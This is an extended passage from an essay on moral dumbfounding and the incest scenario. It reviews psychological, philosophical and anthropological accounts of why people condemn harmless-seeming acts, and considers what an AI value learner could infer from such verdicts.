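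These figures matter to a value learner because it has to infer what a person's verdict is based on. Suppose a participant thinks there is a four in five chance that the siblings will suffer lasting damage, counts that damage as 10 points of badness, and has no other objection. Her condemnation then reflects 8 points of expected harm. A learner that assumes she believes the story's stipulations will record the expected harm as zero and assign all 8 points to incest as such. It will then oppose harmless cases on her behalf, even though she doesn't object to them.

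### How the interview changed what people said

Haidt could reply that participants began with doubts that the act was harmless, but the interviewer argued them out of those doubts and they still condemned the siblings. Royzman and colleagues ran their second study to find out whether the arguments had worked.

They interviewed 28 undergraduates individually, using the same story with an added line that the siblings had no regrets. Those who objected to the act chose their reasons from a printed list. Two reasons were that the act would actually harm the siblings or people close to them, two were only that it *could* have harmed them, and the fifth was inbreeding. Participants could also add their own reasons or pick a sixth option, which began "I don't have a strong reason at this point" and added that the act just felt wrong.

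The interviewer then read out a fixed speech that repeated the stipulations of harmlessness and ended by calling it "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". He asked participants again for their judgment and then for their reasons, telling them to bear in mind that there was no harm. After that, they reached the last page of the booklet, which asked whether they could believe that the relationship would be unaffected and that nothing bad would come of it.

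Twenty-one of the 28 condemned the act. Nineteen of them heard the speech, and none changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from about 2 to about 0.3, and 15 chose the sixth option at some point. In an interview like Haidt's, these people would have looked dumbfounded. Yet on the last page, all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe the relationship would be unaffected.

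So the speech had changed what participants were willing to say but had hardly changed what they believed. They were like a juror whom the judge has told to ignore a confession. She can keep it out of the discussion, but she can't make herself stop believing that the man confessed.

Participants even dropped reasons that the speech had not answered. The most popular item at the start, which 12 of the 21 chose, was that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally. That possibility is still a reason to object even if no harm occurred, but most people gave it up with the rest. Ten participants had also added objections based on rules. Six of these were at first unsupported declarations such as "It's immoral", but became claims about norms when the interviewer asked for more, for instance that incest is inherently immoral and that this was incest. Seven of the ten later chose the sixth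 option anyway.

At the end, the researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 participants, and all of them agreed they should not have withdrawn their reasons about harm. About a third could not say why they had. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had understood that they were supposed to assume no harm was done. These answers support the researchers' suspicion that participants in the 2000 experiment had dropped the subject of harm out of politeness.

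The study is small, all its participants came from one course on judgment and decisions, and the printed list made it easier to drop reasons than an open conversation would. The credulity checks also came after the verdict, when people may have wanted to look consistent. The researchers reduced this problem in their third study by leaving weeks between the questions. Even so, the study shows that a person's failure to produce a reason under questioning is poor evidence that they have none. Developers who have an AI system argue with people to find out which of their values survive should expect some people to fail to give reasons they do have.

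Five of the seven participants who thought the act was OK also said they could not believe that nothing bad would come of it, which is awkward for the harm-belief reading. For those five, expecting some harm was not enough to make the act wrong. The seven differed much more from the 21 who condemned the act on whether the relationship would survive undamaged. Only one of the seven doubted that it would, against 19 of the 21.

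### A gamble that paid off

Listeners can also accept the whole story and still think Julie and Mark did something dangerous. In Railton's view, the pair escaped harm by luck. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued in 2012 that their act was reckless, because people have to decide what to do before they know the outcome.

Julie and Mark use two contraceptives to avoid a pregnancy, but the story mentions no precaution to protect their relationship, which is unharmed only because the author stipulates it. If one in five pairs of siblings who did this ended up estranged, the other four pairs could tell a story just like Julie and Mark's. A listener could believe all four stories and still condemn all five decisions because of the risk.

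This argument explains why "no harm was done" persuades so few people, and research on other kinds of wrongdoing supports it. In *Mental states*, Kupfer (2026) reviews experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by whether the agent wanted and expected harm. Outcomes counted for much more when people decided on blame and punishment. The interviewer asked whether the act was wrong, but his main argument was about its outcome, which matters less to that judgment.

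But the same research creates a difficulty for Jacobson, because Julie and Mark neither wanted nor expected harm. He has to argue that they should have seen the danger, and explain why taking this risk is a moral matter. Two old friends who spend a night together may well be risking their friendship, but most people would call that unwise at worst.

According to Royzman and colleagues, Jacobson also pointed out that almost every tradition in Western ethics gives some reason to condemn the siblings, including traditions that judge acts by rules or by character. The interviewer accepted only harm that actually happened as a reason. A participant who reasoned from one of those other traditions may have agreed that she had no "argument" only because the interviewer kept rejecting hers.

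### Stories that readers will not accept

Readers of fiction usually accept what an author stipulates, such as dragons or time travel, but they balk if the author writes that a mother did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance, and they disagree about whether readers are unable or unwilling to imagine such things. Tamar Szabó Gendler has argued that readers are unwilling, because they suspect the author wants them to apply the view to the real world.

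Her explanation fits the interview about Julie and Mark. A student who says it was OK for them to make love is talking about two invented people, but she may reasonably fear that the interviewer will take it as her view on incest in general. She can avoid that by declining to go along with the story.

The standard puzzle concerns moral claims, but the harmlessness stipulations are factual. Nobody asks the listener to imagine that harming a sister is fine. A simpler explanation for resistance to factual claims is that people find it hard to set aside what they know about the world. Royzman and colleagues cite experiments in which readers had trouble with a story about cats eating carrots even after being told that the cats were vegetarian. In another, Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people invented cases suggesting that a taste for risk made someone either a better or a worse firefighter. People's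 judgments barely changed when they were then told that the evidence was worthless.

A value learner should distinguish people who can't set aside what they know about incest from people who won't say the act is "OK". If someone can't set that knowledge aside, her condemnation is a fair verdict on ordinary cases, and the learner can use it as evidence about them. Someone else may refuse to say "OK" because she fears what it would seem to endorse. Her refusal is evidence of how she thinks her answer would be taken, and may reveal very little about her view of incest between siblings.

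### Incest and calamity in Madagascar

In some places the expected harm is much greater than anything Haidt's students mentioned. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long anthropological fieldwork among three peoples of Madagascar, who believe that incest causes crops to fail, canoes to overturn at sea, children to die and babies to be born with horns. Their usual word for incest is *loza*, which means calamity.

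These disasters do not depend on anyone's intentions. The anthropologists told a couple of people a story about a brother and sister who were separated at birth, met as adults and slept together without knowing they were related. The listeners said the pair were not at fault, but that the act would still bring terrible misfortune on their children and families. In everyday matters, the same communities care a great deal about intentions. Someone who kills a neighbour's chicken by accident apologises and replaces it with one of their own, but someone who does it on purpose may have to answer to the village assembly.

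Contraception and secrecy would not reassure anyone who held these beliefs, and a story in which the siblings live happily ever after would seem false to them. This seems to be the clearest example of the harm-belief reading. The case also fits the dyadic template rather poorly, because the harm would occur whether or not anyone intended it and would fall largely on people who had no part in the act.

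When Astuti and Bloch asked *why* incest causes calamity, however, their informants were stumped, and the many answers they offered mostly restated the need for the taboo. The anthropologists argue that people in these villages experience kinship as a permanent order that outlasts the particular people who are fathers or sisters at any given time. In their view, incest raises the thought that the rules behind this order might be mere convention. So a villager who hears about Julie and Mark may be asking himself what sort of society would allow incest, and how anyone could live there, rather than thinking about two people in a cabin.

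Astuti and Bloch suggest that something similar happened to the students in Virginia, who grew frustrated because the interviewer made them defend, alone and by argument, a rule they had never thought of as their own invention. This is a conjecture, because Astuti and Bloch neither ran the experiment in Madagascar nor asked the students what they had in mind. If it is correct, the students were worried about a harm that no fact about Julie and Mark could exclude, because it would come from permitting the act, not from the act itself. A learner could still investigate this harm, since societies differ in what they permit. But it would have to find out what happens when a community gives up such a rule, which is much harder than finding out how two siblings are getting on.

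### Harms that nobody thinks wrong

The view that people still believe someone is harmed explains why they condemn the siblings despite the stipulations. It also has to explain why the harm these people expect makes the act *wrong*, because people excuse many harms.

In one example that Royzman and Borislow collected in 2022, a boxer hits his opponent to win a match. In another, Jen, a student, breaks up with Greg, knowing that it will make him miserable, because a relationship would take time she needs to win an internship. Participants agreed that the harm was foreseeable and that the agent had put his or her own interests first, but denied that the act was wrong. Royzman and Borislow concluded that no single template turns perceived harm into a judgment of wrongdoing.

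Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, replied that people condemn a harm when they think it is unjust. They first gave 301 Americans the same kinds of scenario and also asked whether the act was unjust or unfair. Most people saw no injustice in any of the scenarios, and judgments of injustice and wrongness were associated in every one.

They then rewrote four of the scenarios to make them clearly fair or clearly unfair, and gave each of 888 people one version. In the unfair versions, the boxer won with an illegal punch, and Jen left without explanation although Greg had always been considerate. Far more people called the acts wrong in the unfair versions than in the fair ones. On a scale from 0 (the change made no difference to people's answers) to 1 (the change fully determined them), the effect was 0.84 for the boxer and smallest, at 0.29, for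 an employer who let two of his staff go.

Royzman and Borislow (2023) replied that their earlier studies had also found acts that people considered unjust but not wrong. They explain moral judgment by what they call a database of exemplars, which they argue also accounts for all of Kürthy and Sousa's findings. Piazza and Sousa take a less exclusive view than either side, holding that one act can seem harmful, unjust and disrespectful to authority at once, and that each impression can add to the judgment that it is wrong.

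Schein and Gray can reply that their theory requires a broken norm as well as harm, and in boxing only an illegal punch breaks a rule. This answers the objection about boxers, but it weakens the claim that harm is what people object to in the case of Julie and Mark. The siblings consented, as boxers do, and neither treated the other unfairly. The hurt that listeners expect is much like the hurt that Greg suffers, which people forgive. The most obvious difference is that Julie and Mark broke a rule about brothers and sisters. Several students in Royzman's interviews gave that rule as a reason in its own right, before the interviewer told them that no harm was done.

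## The view that people value the rule or the sacred thing for its own sake

The students who told Royzman's interviewer that incest is inherently immoral, and that this was incest, may have given a complete answer, because reasons have to stop somewhere. *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), gives the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy. He wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. Hume concludes that people cannot want everything for the sake of something else, so they must want some things for their own sake.

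Anyone who values something for its own sake will run out of reasons when pressed to justify it, so dumbfounding alone cannot count against a judgment. Someone who hates pain, for example, would be dumbfounded after a few questions from an interviewer as persistent as Haidt's, but nobody thinks this makes him wrong to hate pain.

Being unable to explain a condemnation is weak evidence of a terminal value. Hume's argument shows that a person must value some things without a further reason, but it doesn't show which things. People can also fail to give a reason because they have forgotten it, because an interviewer has ruled it out, or because they never had one. Most of the students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed said at some point that they had no strong reason, yet they still expected the siblings in the incest scenario to suffer.

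### When a judgment without reasons counts as a value

Hume thought that blame is a feeling, but that it should wait until reason has settled the facts. If we don't know whether a dead man was the aggressor, we can't say whether his killer is guilty. Hume contrasts Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was, with Nero, who knowingly killed his mother. Only Nero's case is a pure test of our feelings about the act, because no fact is missing. The story of Julie and Mark is a pure test only for listeners who believe its stipulations that the siblings come to no harm. So before a learner records a terminal value, it needs reason to think that the person would still condemn the siblings if she were convinced of this. That condition alone excludes many people, since most of those who call breaking a norm inherently wrong go on to mention its consequences.

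Her verdicts should also depend on whatever she says she values, just as someone who hates pain dislikes both toothache and burns. If she values kinship, she should object just as much when the siblings are too old to have children, and should stop objecting if they turn out not to be related.

Someone who values a rule for its own sake should also stand by her reaction when it is broken. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, treat values as people's best judgments of what is good, reached by thinking, and distinguish them from desires. In the cockroach task from the 2000 dumbfounding experiment, someone who refuses the juice even though the cockroach was sterile may have no reason to give, but she would probably be happy to lose her squeamishness. She might well refuse a pill that would make her comfortable with incest. A reaction is much more plausibly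 an expression of a value if the person wants to keep it than if she would be glad to lose it.

### Autonomy, community and divinity

A good deal of anthropology suggests that people hold moral rules that are not meant to prevent injury. Richard Shweder, whose work in Bhubaneswar helped start the dispute about harmless offences, distinguishes three ethics. The ethics of autonomy treats a person as an individual with preferences and rights, and condemns hurting or cheating people. The ethics of community treats a person as a member of a family, caste or other group, and condemns failures of duty and respect. The ethics of divinity treats a person as carrying something holy, and condemns degrading it even if nobody minds.

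Julie and Mark did nothing obviously wrong by the ethics of autonomy, since both consented and both enjoyed it. But they failed to behave as a brother and sister should by the ethics of community, and they defiled themselves by the ethics of divinity, even though they enjoyed it. Someone who judges by the ethics of community or divinity can accept every stipulation in the story and still have a reason to condemn the siblings, though an interviewer in Virginia might not accept that reason.

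Many people do not separate such rules from the rest of morality. Lim and Baron report that Shweder and two colleagues found few people in a Hindu village who distinguished morality from convention, a distinction Turiel had thought everyone made.

Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory from Shweder's scheme and their own interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia. They proposed that people are born with at least five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), which cultures develop to different degrees. According to the theory, sanctity grew out of disgust. Disgust first protected people from rotten food and infection and later extended to threats to the soul, so people feel something like revulsion when they see a sacred thing degraded.

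Debunkers such as Kelly tell nearly the same history. Kelly uses the origin of disgust in avoiding infection to explain why disgust misfires, while Haidt uses it to explain why people have a moral concern that educated Westerners overlook. Evidence for the history therefore does not show whether the error reading or the terminal-value reading is correct. If Haidt's theory is right, a learner should expect many people to condemn acts out of a sense of sanctity, but it must still find out whether a particular person stands by that sense.

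### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) gave that name to values that resist trade-offs with anything else, especially money. They proposed that such values come from rules about what people may do, and that people who hold them care about their own part in an act as well as its results.

Baron and Leshner give examples of the signs expected in someone with a protected value. A person with a protected value for forests says that no economic gain could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. She tends to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. She won't buy shares in a logging company even if her purchase would make no difference to any forest. She is less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several. The suggestion of a trade-off makes her angry, and she tends to believe that nobody ever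 really has to make one.

Many people seem to treat incest this way. A listener with a protected value against it would care little that Julie and Mark did it only once, or that it brought them closer.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a similar group of values, which he called sacred values. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote his definition, which says that a moral community treats a sacred value as having "infinite and transcendental significance" and refuses to compare it with ordinary goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people responded to proposals to put a monetary price on sacred values with outrage and moral cleansing, in which they tried to reaffirm their own commitment to the value.

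Tetlock's work suggests another reason why people become dumbfounded. Defending the incest taboo by argument means treating it as something that could be refuted. Someone who holds the taboo sacred may think the interviewer's question is improper, and may answer "It's just wrong" to end the discussion. She does not think she has failed to give a reason, because she does not think one is called for.

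But sacred values are more flexible than this suggests. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they would otherwise find outrageous if someone describes it as routine or tragic. Letting a child die to save money sounds monstrous, but most people will accept that a hospital with one liver and two dying children has to choose between them.

A value learner cannot just record an absolute value as its holder states it. Baron and Leshner give the example of surveys that ask how much tax people would pay to save a forest. If one person says the forest is worth infinitely much, the average is infinite and the other answers no longer affect it. If someone else places infinite value on the cancer treatment that the same money would buy, the survey produces no usable result. A reward function that averages over many people has the same problem.

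### How firmly people hold them

Baron and Leshner suspected that people often call a value absolute because they haven't thought of the exceptions. They cite a 1983 survey in which 89% of Americans agreed that they believed in free speech for everyone, whatever their views, but only 29% would let Nazis or the Ku Klux Klan put their case on public television. The two answers may be consistent, since free speech need not include a right to appear on television. So Baron and Leshner asked people to think of their own exceptions.

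In the first of seven experiments, an interviewer read 50 students a list of thirteen situations, such as electing a politician who had made racist comments. Students called 57% of the situations unacceptable however great the benefits. The figure ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company that dumps its trash in a river. The interviewer then told the students that some of these might not really be protected values, and asked them to think of benefits that would make each situation acceptable. The students thought of such benefits for about half of the values, but withdrew only about 10% of their original refusals.

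In another experiment, some people had to think of exceptions for only half of the eight items, which included causing the extinction of fish species. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items but stayed at about 46% on the others. Finding an exception to one absolute rule apparently did not lead people to look for exceptions to others. Most of the exceptions they found were limited to sacrificing lives to save more lives, or species to save more species.

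The next challenge to this view concerned risk. People played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some of those who ate it or wipe out a wild plant. Some said a given harm was never acceptable and they would approve the wheat only if there was no harm. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, the same people approved it in 43% of cases, compared with about 8% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

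If a person accepts even a tiny risk of some harm for a finite benefit, she places a finite value on avoiding that harm. Suppose she weighs risks in the usual way, by multiplying the harm by its probability. If she accepts a probability *p* of the harm in return for a sure benefit worth *B*, the harm can be no worse for her than *B* divided by *p*. For example, if she accepts a one in 100,000 chance of an extinction for a benefit worth 1 point, she must think the extinction is at most 100,000 points bad. If she thought it infinitely bad, she would not accept any chance of it.

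She may, however, have treated one in 100,000 as zero, in which case we can't infer from her choice how bad she thinks extinction is. In their last experiment, Baron and Leshner therefore varied the amount of harm as well as its probability, from 1 to 125 occurrences of harms such as the painful death of a dolphin. People with protected values were less willing to allow the harm than people without them, but the number of occurrences affected both groups about equally. This contradicts the claim, which people with protected values often make, that the amount doesn't matter.

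Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". The results clearly show that the opinions are strong, but "weakly held" goes too far. Most people challenged to find exceptions kept most of their absolute rules, and some kept a rule even after thinking of an exception to it. The samples were small (about fifty people in most experiments) and consisted mainly of students. An interviewer who suggests that participants' values may not be real also puts them under some of the same pressure as one who keeps repeating that no harm was done.

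The experiments challenge the claim that these values are absolute, but people can value something for its own sake without valuing it absolutely. Hume's man hates pain for its own sake and still goes to the dentist. Parents love their children for their own sake and don't spend every penny on them. If the member of the Scottish Parliament's committee would drop her objection to incest to spare enough families a police investigation, she has shown how much weight she gives the rule, which may still be a terminal value. A learner would be wrong to take her refusal to make trade-offs literally and enforce the rule whatever the consequences, and also wrong to discard the rule because she gave way once.

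Baron and Leshner suggest measuring such values by asking about small amounts and low probabilities, where people are willing to trade, and extrapolating to larger ones. They say they don't know whether people would accept the result as their own view. If a person rejects the extrapolated trade-off, it probably doesn't reflect what she values.

### Whether purity is a domain of its own

Psychologists also disagree about whether a concern for purity or sanctity is a separate part of moral judgment. If it is, someone who condemns Julie and Mark's incest on grounds of sanctity will probably condemn other impure acts too, and a learner could predict those verdicts from this one. If "purity" is only a label for a mixed collection of offences, her verdict on Julie and Mark is a poor guide to whether she would condemn cleaning a bathroom with the flag.

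Gray and Keeney (2015) gave two reasons to doubt the evidence for a separate purity domain. First, people's ratings of how harmful and how impure acts were correlated above 0.86, so one rating predicted about three quarters of the variation in the other. Second, the stories researchers used to represent impurity were stranger and less severe than those they used to represent harm. A study that compares an ordinary assault with sex with a dead chicken may therefore find a difference caused by strangeness or severity rather than purity.

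Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022), in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, collected 63 acts that earlier researchers had used as violations of purity. They divided these into acts that threatened the person's own health, such as stepping barefoot in vomit, and acts that had nothing to do with health, such as selling one's soul on a dare or writing "666" in a Bible. In four studies, Americans recruited online rated how immoral such acts were and how they felt about them. The researchers asked separately about feeling "disgusted" and "grossed-out", because people often say they are disgusted when they mean they are outraged.

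Acts that threatened health grossed people out but hardly angered them, and people rarely thought them immoral. Of these 31 acts, only eating one's dog after it had died naturally was rated more than barely immoral. People judged the other group of acts somewhat more immoral and reacted with disgust and anger, much as they did to mild cases of hurting someone else.

Moral foundations theorists had also proposed that violations of purity are special because they taint the soul. In the third study, 1,312 participants rated acts on a scale from 1 (extremely beneficial to the soul) to 7 (extremely tainting). Harming other people averaged 6.2, offences against purity unrelated to health 5.3, and threats to one's own health 4.4. Participants seem to have used "tainting" as another word for "immoral".

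Harm did not explain all of the reactions that Kollareth and colleagues measured. Their last study controlled for how much each act harmed someone else, how intentional it was and how weird it seemed. Whether the act threatened health still explained a further 18% of the variation in disgust, but only about 1% of the variation in judgments of immorality.

Defenders of a purity domain have a good reply, which Kollareth and colleagues anticipate. The researchers wanted to separate danger to health from offence against a sacred or sexual norm, so they left out acts that combine the two, which they think include incest. A defender can say that this combination is the essence of purity, so the study removed what it was meant to examine. The remaining acts were also mostly mild, and Kollareth and colleagues accept that more serious offences against purity might produce a different pattern. Their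 results are therefore a good reason not to treat "purity" as a single quantity that a learner can measure with a few stories, but they are much weaker evidence about why people condemn Julie and Mark.

### Whether God can be a victim

De Villiers (2019), in *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited*, argues that the 1993 interviews, which were used as evidence for pluralism, the view that morality has several separate foundations, never showed that people condemned acts they thought harmless. The interviewers asked "Is anyone hurt by what [the actor] did?", but a person can be harmed without being hurt, for example by losing her reputation without finding out. The interviewers had also told participants about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, which made participants more likely to understand "hurt" in the physical sense.

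De Villiers also objects to the word "anyone", which suggests an individual person. Shweder's informants in India thought souls, the dead, the gods and the natural order could be harmed, and some Christians hold similar beliefs. A poorer Brazilian who said nobody was hurt may have believed the act had injured God or the community. De Villiers adds that participants who said seeing the act would bother them may have counted their own distress as a harm. The interviews would then show only that people condemn some acts that hurt no individual, which is less than Haidt and his colleagues need.

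This reinterpretation is possible, but De Villiers has no new data to show that participants thought this way. The old data contain at most a small hint of it, in the two stories about conventions. Poorer participants judged a boy who broke his school's uniform rule more harshly than a man who ate with his hands, and De Villiers suggests that only the boy harmed an authority. But the participants might equally have thought that disobedience is wrong in itself.

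When Gray made similar arguments, pluralists replied that the people they interviewed had said nobody was hurt. They also accept that harm matters in every culture, and claim only that some cultures add other concerns. Their sharper complaint, like the accusation of a bait and switch, is that Gray stretches the word "harm" too far. They call this Procrustean, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed. De Villiers partly agrees, and says that Gray's definition of harm leaves the crucial word "damage" undefined.

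A value learner does not need to decide whether to call such things harms or violations of sanctity. Suppose a woman condemns Julie and Mark because she believes that incest offends God. Her verdict depends on that belief under either label, and the learner can ask whether she would still condemn them if she lost her faith. If she would not, she values the rule against incest because of God, and she values God's will for its own sake.

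## The view that the condemnation carries knowledge people cannot state

People sometimes keep rules whose purpose they never learned. A cook whose mother taught her never to leave cooked rice out overnight may not know what would go wrong, but her refusal is still evidence that something would. On the tacit-knowledge reading, a listener's condemnation of Julie and Mark is evidence of the same kind. Anyone who accepts this reading has to explain how the reaction could have come to reflect real dangers, and why the person cannot say what those dangers are.

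### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass made the best-known case for trusting such reactions in 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. Polls showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people, and most opponents had little to say beyond calling it repulsive. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though not always for the better. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

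His examples include both of Haidt's main stories. He asks whether anyone can give an argument that matches the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh, or of rape and murder. He thinks that nobody can, and that nobody concludes from this that the horror is suspect. He is more suspicious of people who try to explain the wrongness of incest by its genetic risks alone.

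He concludes only that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence that something is wrong, which stands until someone rebuts it, and that the burden of argument falls on those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition. He also thinks people can put part of the wisdom into words, and he spends much of the essay doing this for cloning, which he says would put the child at risk, confuse family ties and turn children into products. He says the incest taboo keeps clear who is related to whom and stops people from mixing up the roles of brother and sister with those of lovers or spouses. If he is right, Julie's pill and Mark's condom do not remove the objection. Secrecy removes only part of it, because they still have to live with both roles.

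Rape and murder are poor examples for Kass's purpose, because people can argue against them from the victim's suffering. That argument may not match the horror of a murder, but it is a good one, and a dumbfounded person has none. Kass also gives no method for telling the crucial cases from the repugnances people were right to outgrow. Devlin could have placed the same burden of argument on those who wanted to legalise homosexuality. They could have met it, but the burden keeps a mistaken taboo in force until somebody does.

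Kass leaves it unclear whether people learn from repugnance what to hold dear, or only that something they already hold dear is under threat. In the first case a learner would add a new item to the person's values, and in the second it would look for the existing value under threat. Kass also does not explain how a feeling could come to contain wisdom.

### Feelings as trained evaluators

Peter Railton draws on neuroscience in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) to argue that people's feelings come from a flexible learning system, which experience trains. Psychologists had been describing moral intuitions as quick reflexes set off by the right stimulus.

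Joshua Greene (2017), who is less inclined than Railton to trust moral intuitions, retells Railton's main example in a friendly reply, *The rat-a-gorical imperative*. In his version, a defence lawyer has put overwhelming evidence before a jury but senses that she is failing to reach them, and at first she can't say why. The feeling grows until she drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling summed up years of experience that she could not have listed. The lawyer is fictional, but chess masters do something similar when they see a good move without considering the bad ones that weaker players look at.

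Railton says Julie and Mark played Russian roulette with their relationship. His account of feelings explains how listeners could sense the recklessness Jacobson described without being able to name it.

Greene accepts the psychology and asks what such learning needs to go well. It needs good data, meaning enough cases like the ones the person will later judge. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on the ice in Manitoba. It also needs a good trainer, meaning feedback that reflects what the person cares about. A novice will learn to catch the wrong fish if her instructor's idea of a good catch differs from hers.

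The lawyer had faced many juries and learned each time who won. Hardly anyone who condemns Julie and Mark has known adult siblings who slept together and seen how it turned out. Their feelings could still draw on related experience, such as friendships that sex spoiled or family quarrels that lasted for decades. That gives their condemnation some value as evidence, though a learner should give it much less weight than a lawyer's feeling about a jury.

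Greene also distinguishes how flexibly people form an intuition from how flexibly it operates once they have it. A person may learn, through a long and subtle process, to feel horror at pushing strangers off bridges. In the footbridge dilemma, she can override the horror but cannot make it go away. A listener who hears about the two contraceptives is probably in the same position. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, another reply to Railton, concludes that philosophers still have to give reasons for trusting an intuition, even if a sophisticated system produced it.

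The argument about learning also weakens the evolutionary debunking argument. Greene counts natural selection and culture as forms of trial and error, so an animal born afraid of its predators benefits from its ancestors' trial and error. If the aversion to incest evolved, that is a reason to think it once responded to a real danger, even if it does not weaken when a woman takes the pill.

### Storing a value and losing the reason

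The psychologist Cushman (2013) explains why a person might be unable to defend a well-trained reaction. He uses a distinction from machine learning. A *model-based* learner works out what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best results. A *model-free* learner keeps a number for how well each action has turned out in each situation, and picks the action with the highest number.

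The model-free learner updates its number after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (actual outcome − old value)

In Cushman's example, the learner expects an action to be worth 1.3 and gets 2.0. It raises its estimate part of the way, to 1.5, which implies a learning rate of a little under a third.

Suppose a child plays with matches four times, and each time her parents scold her so angrily that she experiences it as −10. With a starting value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.3, her stored value falls to −3, then −5.1, −6.6 and −7.6. She now has a strong aversion to playing with matches, but she has stored only the number, with no record of the scoldings or of her parents' fear of a house fire. If someone asks her why playing with matches is wrong, she has to work out an answer from other things she knows or say that you just don't do it.

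Stored values also spread backwards. When the usual next action in a situation has a bad value, the learner treats that value like a bad outcome and lowers the value of the step that led to the situation. The child may come to dislike picking up the box. Something like this could explain why many adults in the 1993 interviews condemned a brother and sister for just kissing. People can also learn these values by watching others or taking advice, so they can become averse to things they have never done.

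Cushman's best illustration that an action's stored value doesn't depend on its current outcome is an experiment with rats. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants food, and then return it to the lever. The rat keeps pressing under some conditions and stops under others, which suggests that rats have both kinds of learning, one that relies on stored values and one that takes outcomes into account. Julie's pill and Mark's condom resemble the rat's full stomach in that they remove the result that may originally have given the act its value.

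People react similarly to actions they know are harmless. In a 2012 study by Cushman and colleagues, participants fired a fake gun at someone or hit a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels tightened more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that did not look violent. This tightening is a sign of aversion. They could not have expected to hurt anyone, or they would have refused.

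A later series of studies linked this aversion to moral judgment. Participants rated how upset they would feel stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how upset they would feel seeing a footballer break his leg. The first kind of rating strongly predicted whether they condemned sacrificing one person to save several, even when the tasks were two years apart. The second kind predicted it weakly or not at all. These results suggest that people condemn in others what they would hate to do themselves, which helps to close one of the gaps Cofnas found between the aversion to incest and the taboo. However, the results are correlations, and they concern violence rather than incest.

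Cushman counts the condemnation of sibling incest as further evidence because people often still condemn it after accepting that no harm occurred. Royzman's interviews make this doubtful, since some students still expected the siblings to suffer. These students may have been judging the act by its likely results, which requires no stored value.

Even if the verdict comes from a stored value, what it is evidence of depends on what trained that value. The child learned her aversion to matches from her parents' anger, not from fire, so it is a good guide to danger only because they got angry about something dangerous. If they had been just as angry about her writing with her left hand, she would have acquired an equally strong aversion to something harmless.

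### Rules that people repeat without discussing

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, explain how a whole community could pass on verdicts without reasons. They treat moral judgment as a skill of sorting things into categories, which people learn by practice. Just as a frequent traveler can quickly decide what belongs in a suitcase, people find it easier to class an act as wrong each time they do so, until it becomes a habit.

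People learn reasons for condemning lying and killing by arguing about which lies are kind and which killings are self-defence. When incest comes up, someone typically calls it wrong and changes the subject, so most people have plenty of practice at condemning it and almost none at explaining why. McHugh and colleagues give the example of a Scottish committee that rejected a petition to legalise incest without discussing it.

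They also point out that people struggle to explain nonmoral classifications. In experiments, participants had trouble saying why an imaginary creature was or was not a cat. Most people are excellent at identifying cats, so failing to explain a classification is not evidence that it is wrong.

The philosopher Andrew Sneddon also explains dumbfounding by looking beyond the individual. In his social model, people reason about morality together, and a community can hold reasons that its individual members do not. Many people know that antibiotics don't cure a cold but couldn't explain why, though their pharmacist could. A student who condemns Julie and Mark may similarly be relying on other people to know the reasons, and Haidt's interviewer questioned her where she could not consult them. On this account, the learner has to ask someone else for the reasons.

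Sneddon's model works only if someone holds the reasons. McHugh and colleagues' account gives grounds to doubt this, because a community that always changes the subject is unlikely to preserve its reasons intact. Some people, including therapists, anthropologists and Kass, have thought hard about incest, but they do not all give the same reasons.

Kronqvist and Elgabsi, in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, question whether the respondents were dumbfounded at all. They argue that Haidt could call the respondents dumbfounded only by assuming a more substantial view of moral reasoning than he acknowledged. A student who answers "but she's his sister" has given what most of her friends and family would accept as a reason, although the interviewer would not.

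### Fish taboos in Fiji

A rule can also protect people when nobody in the community knows the reason for it. In one of the best-documented cases, women in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji avoid certain sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) examines whether these taboos do any good.

The danger is ciguatera, poisoning by toxins that tiny marine organisms produce and that build up in large predatory fish. It causes vomiting, pain and a burning feeling on the skin, and the toxins can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The acute symptoms lasted about a week on average.

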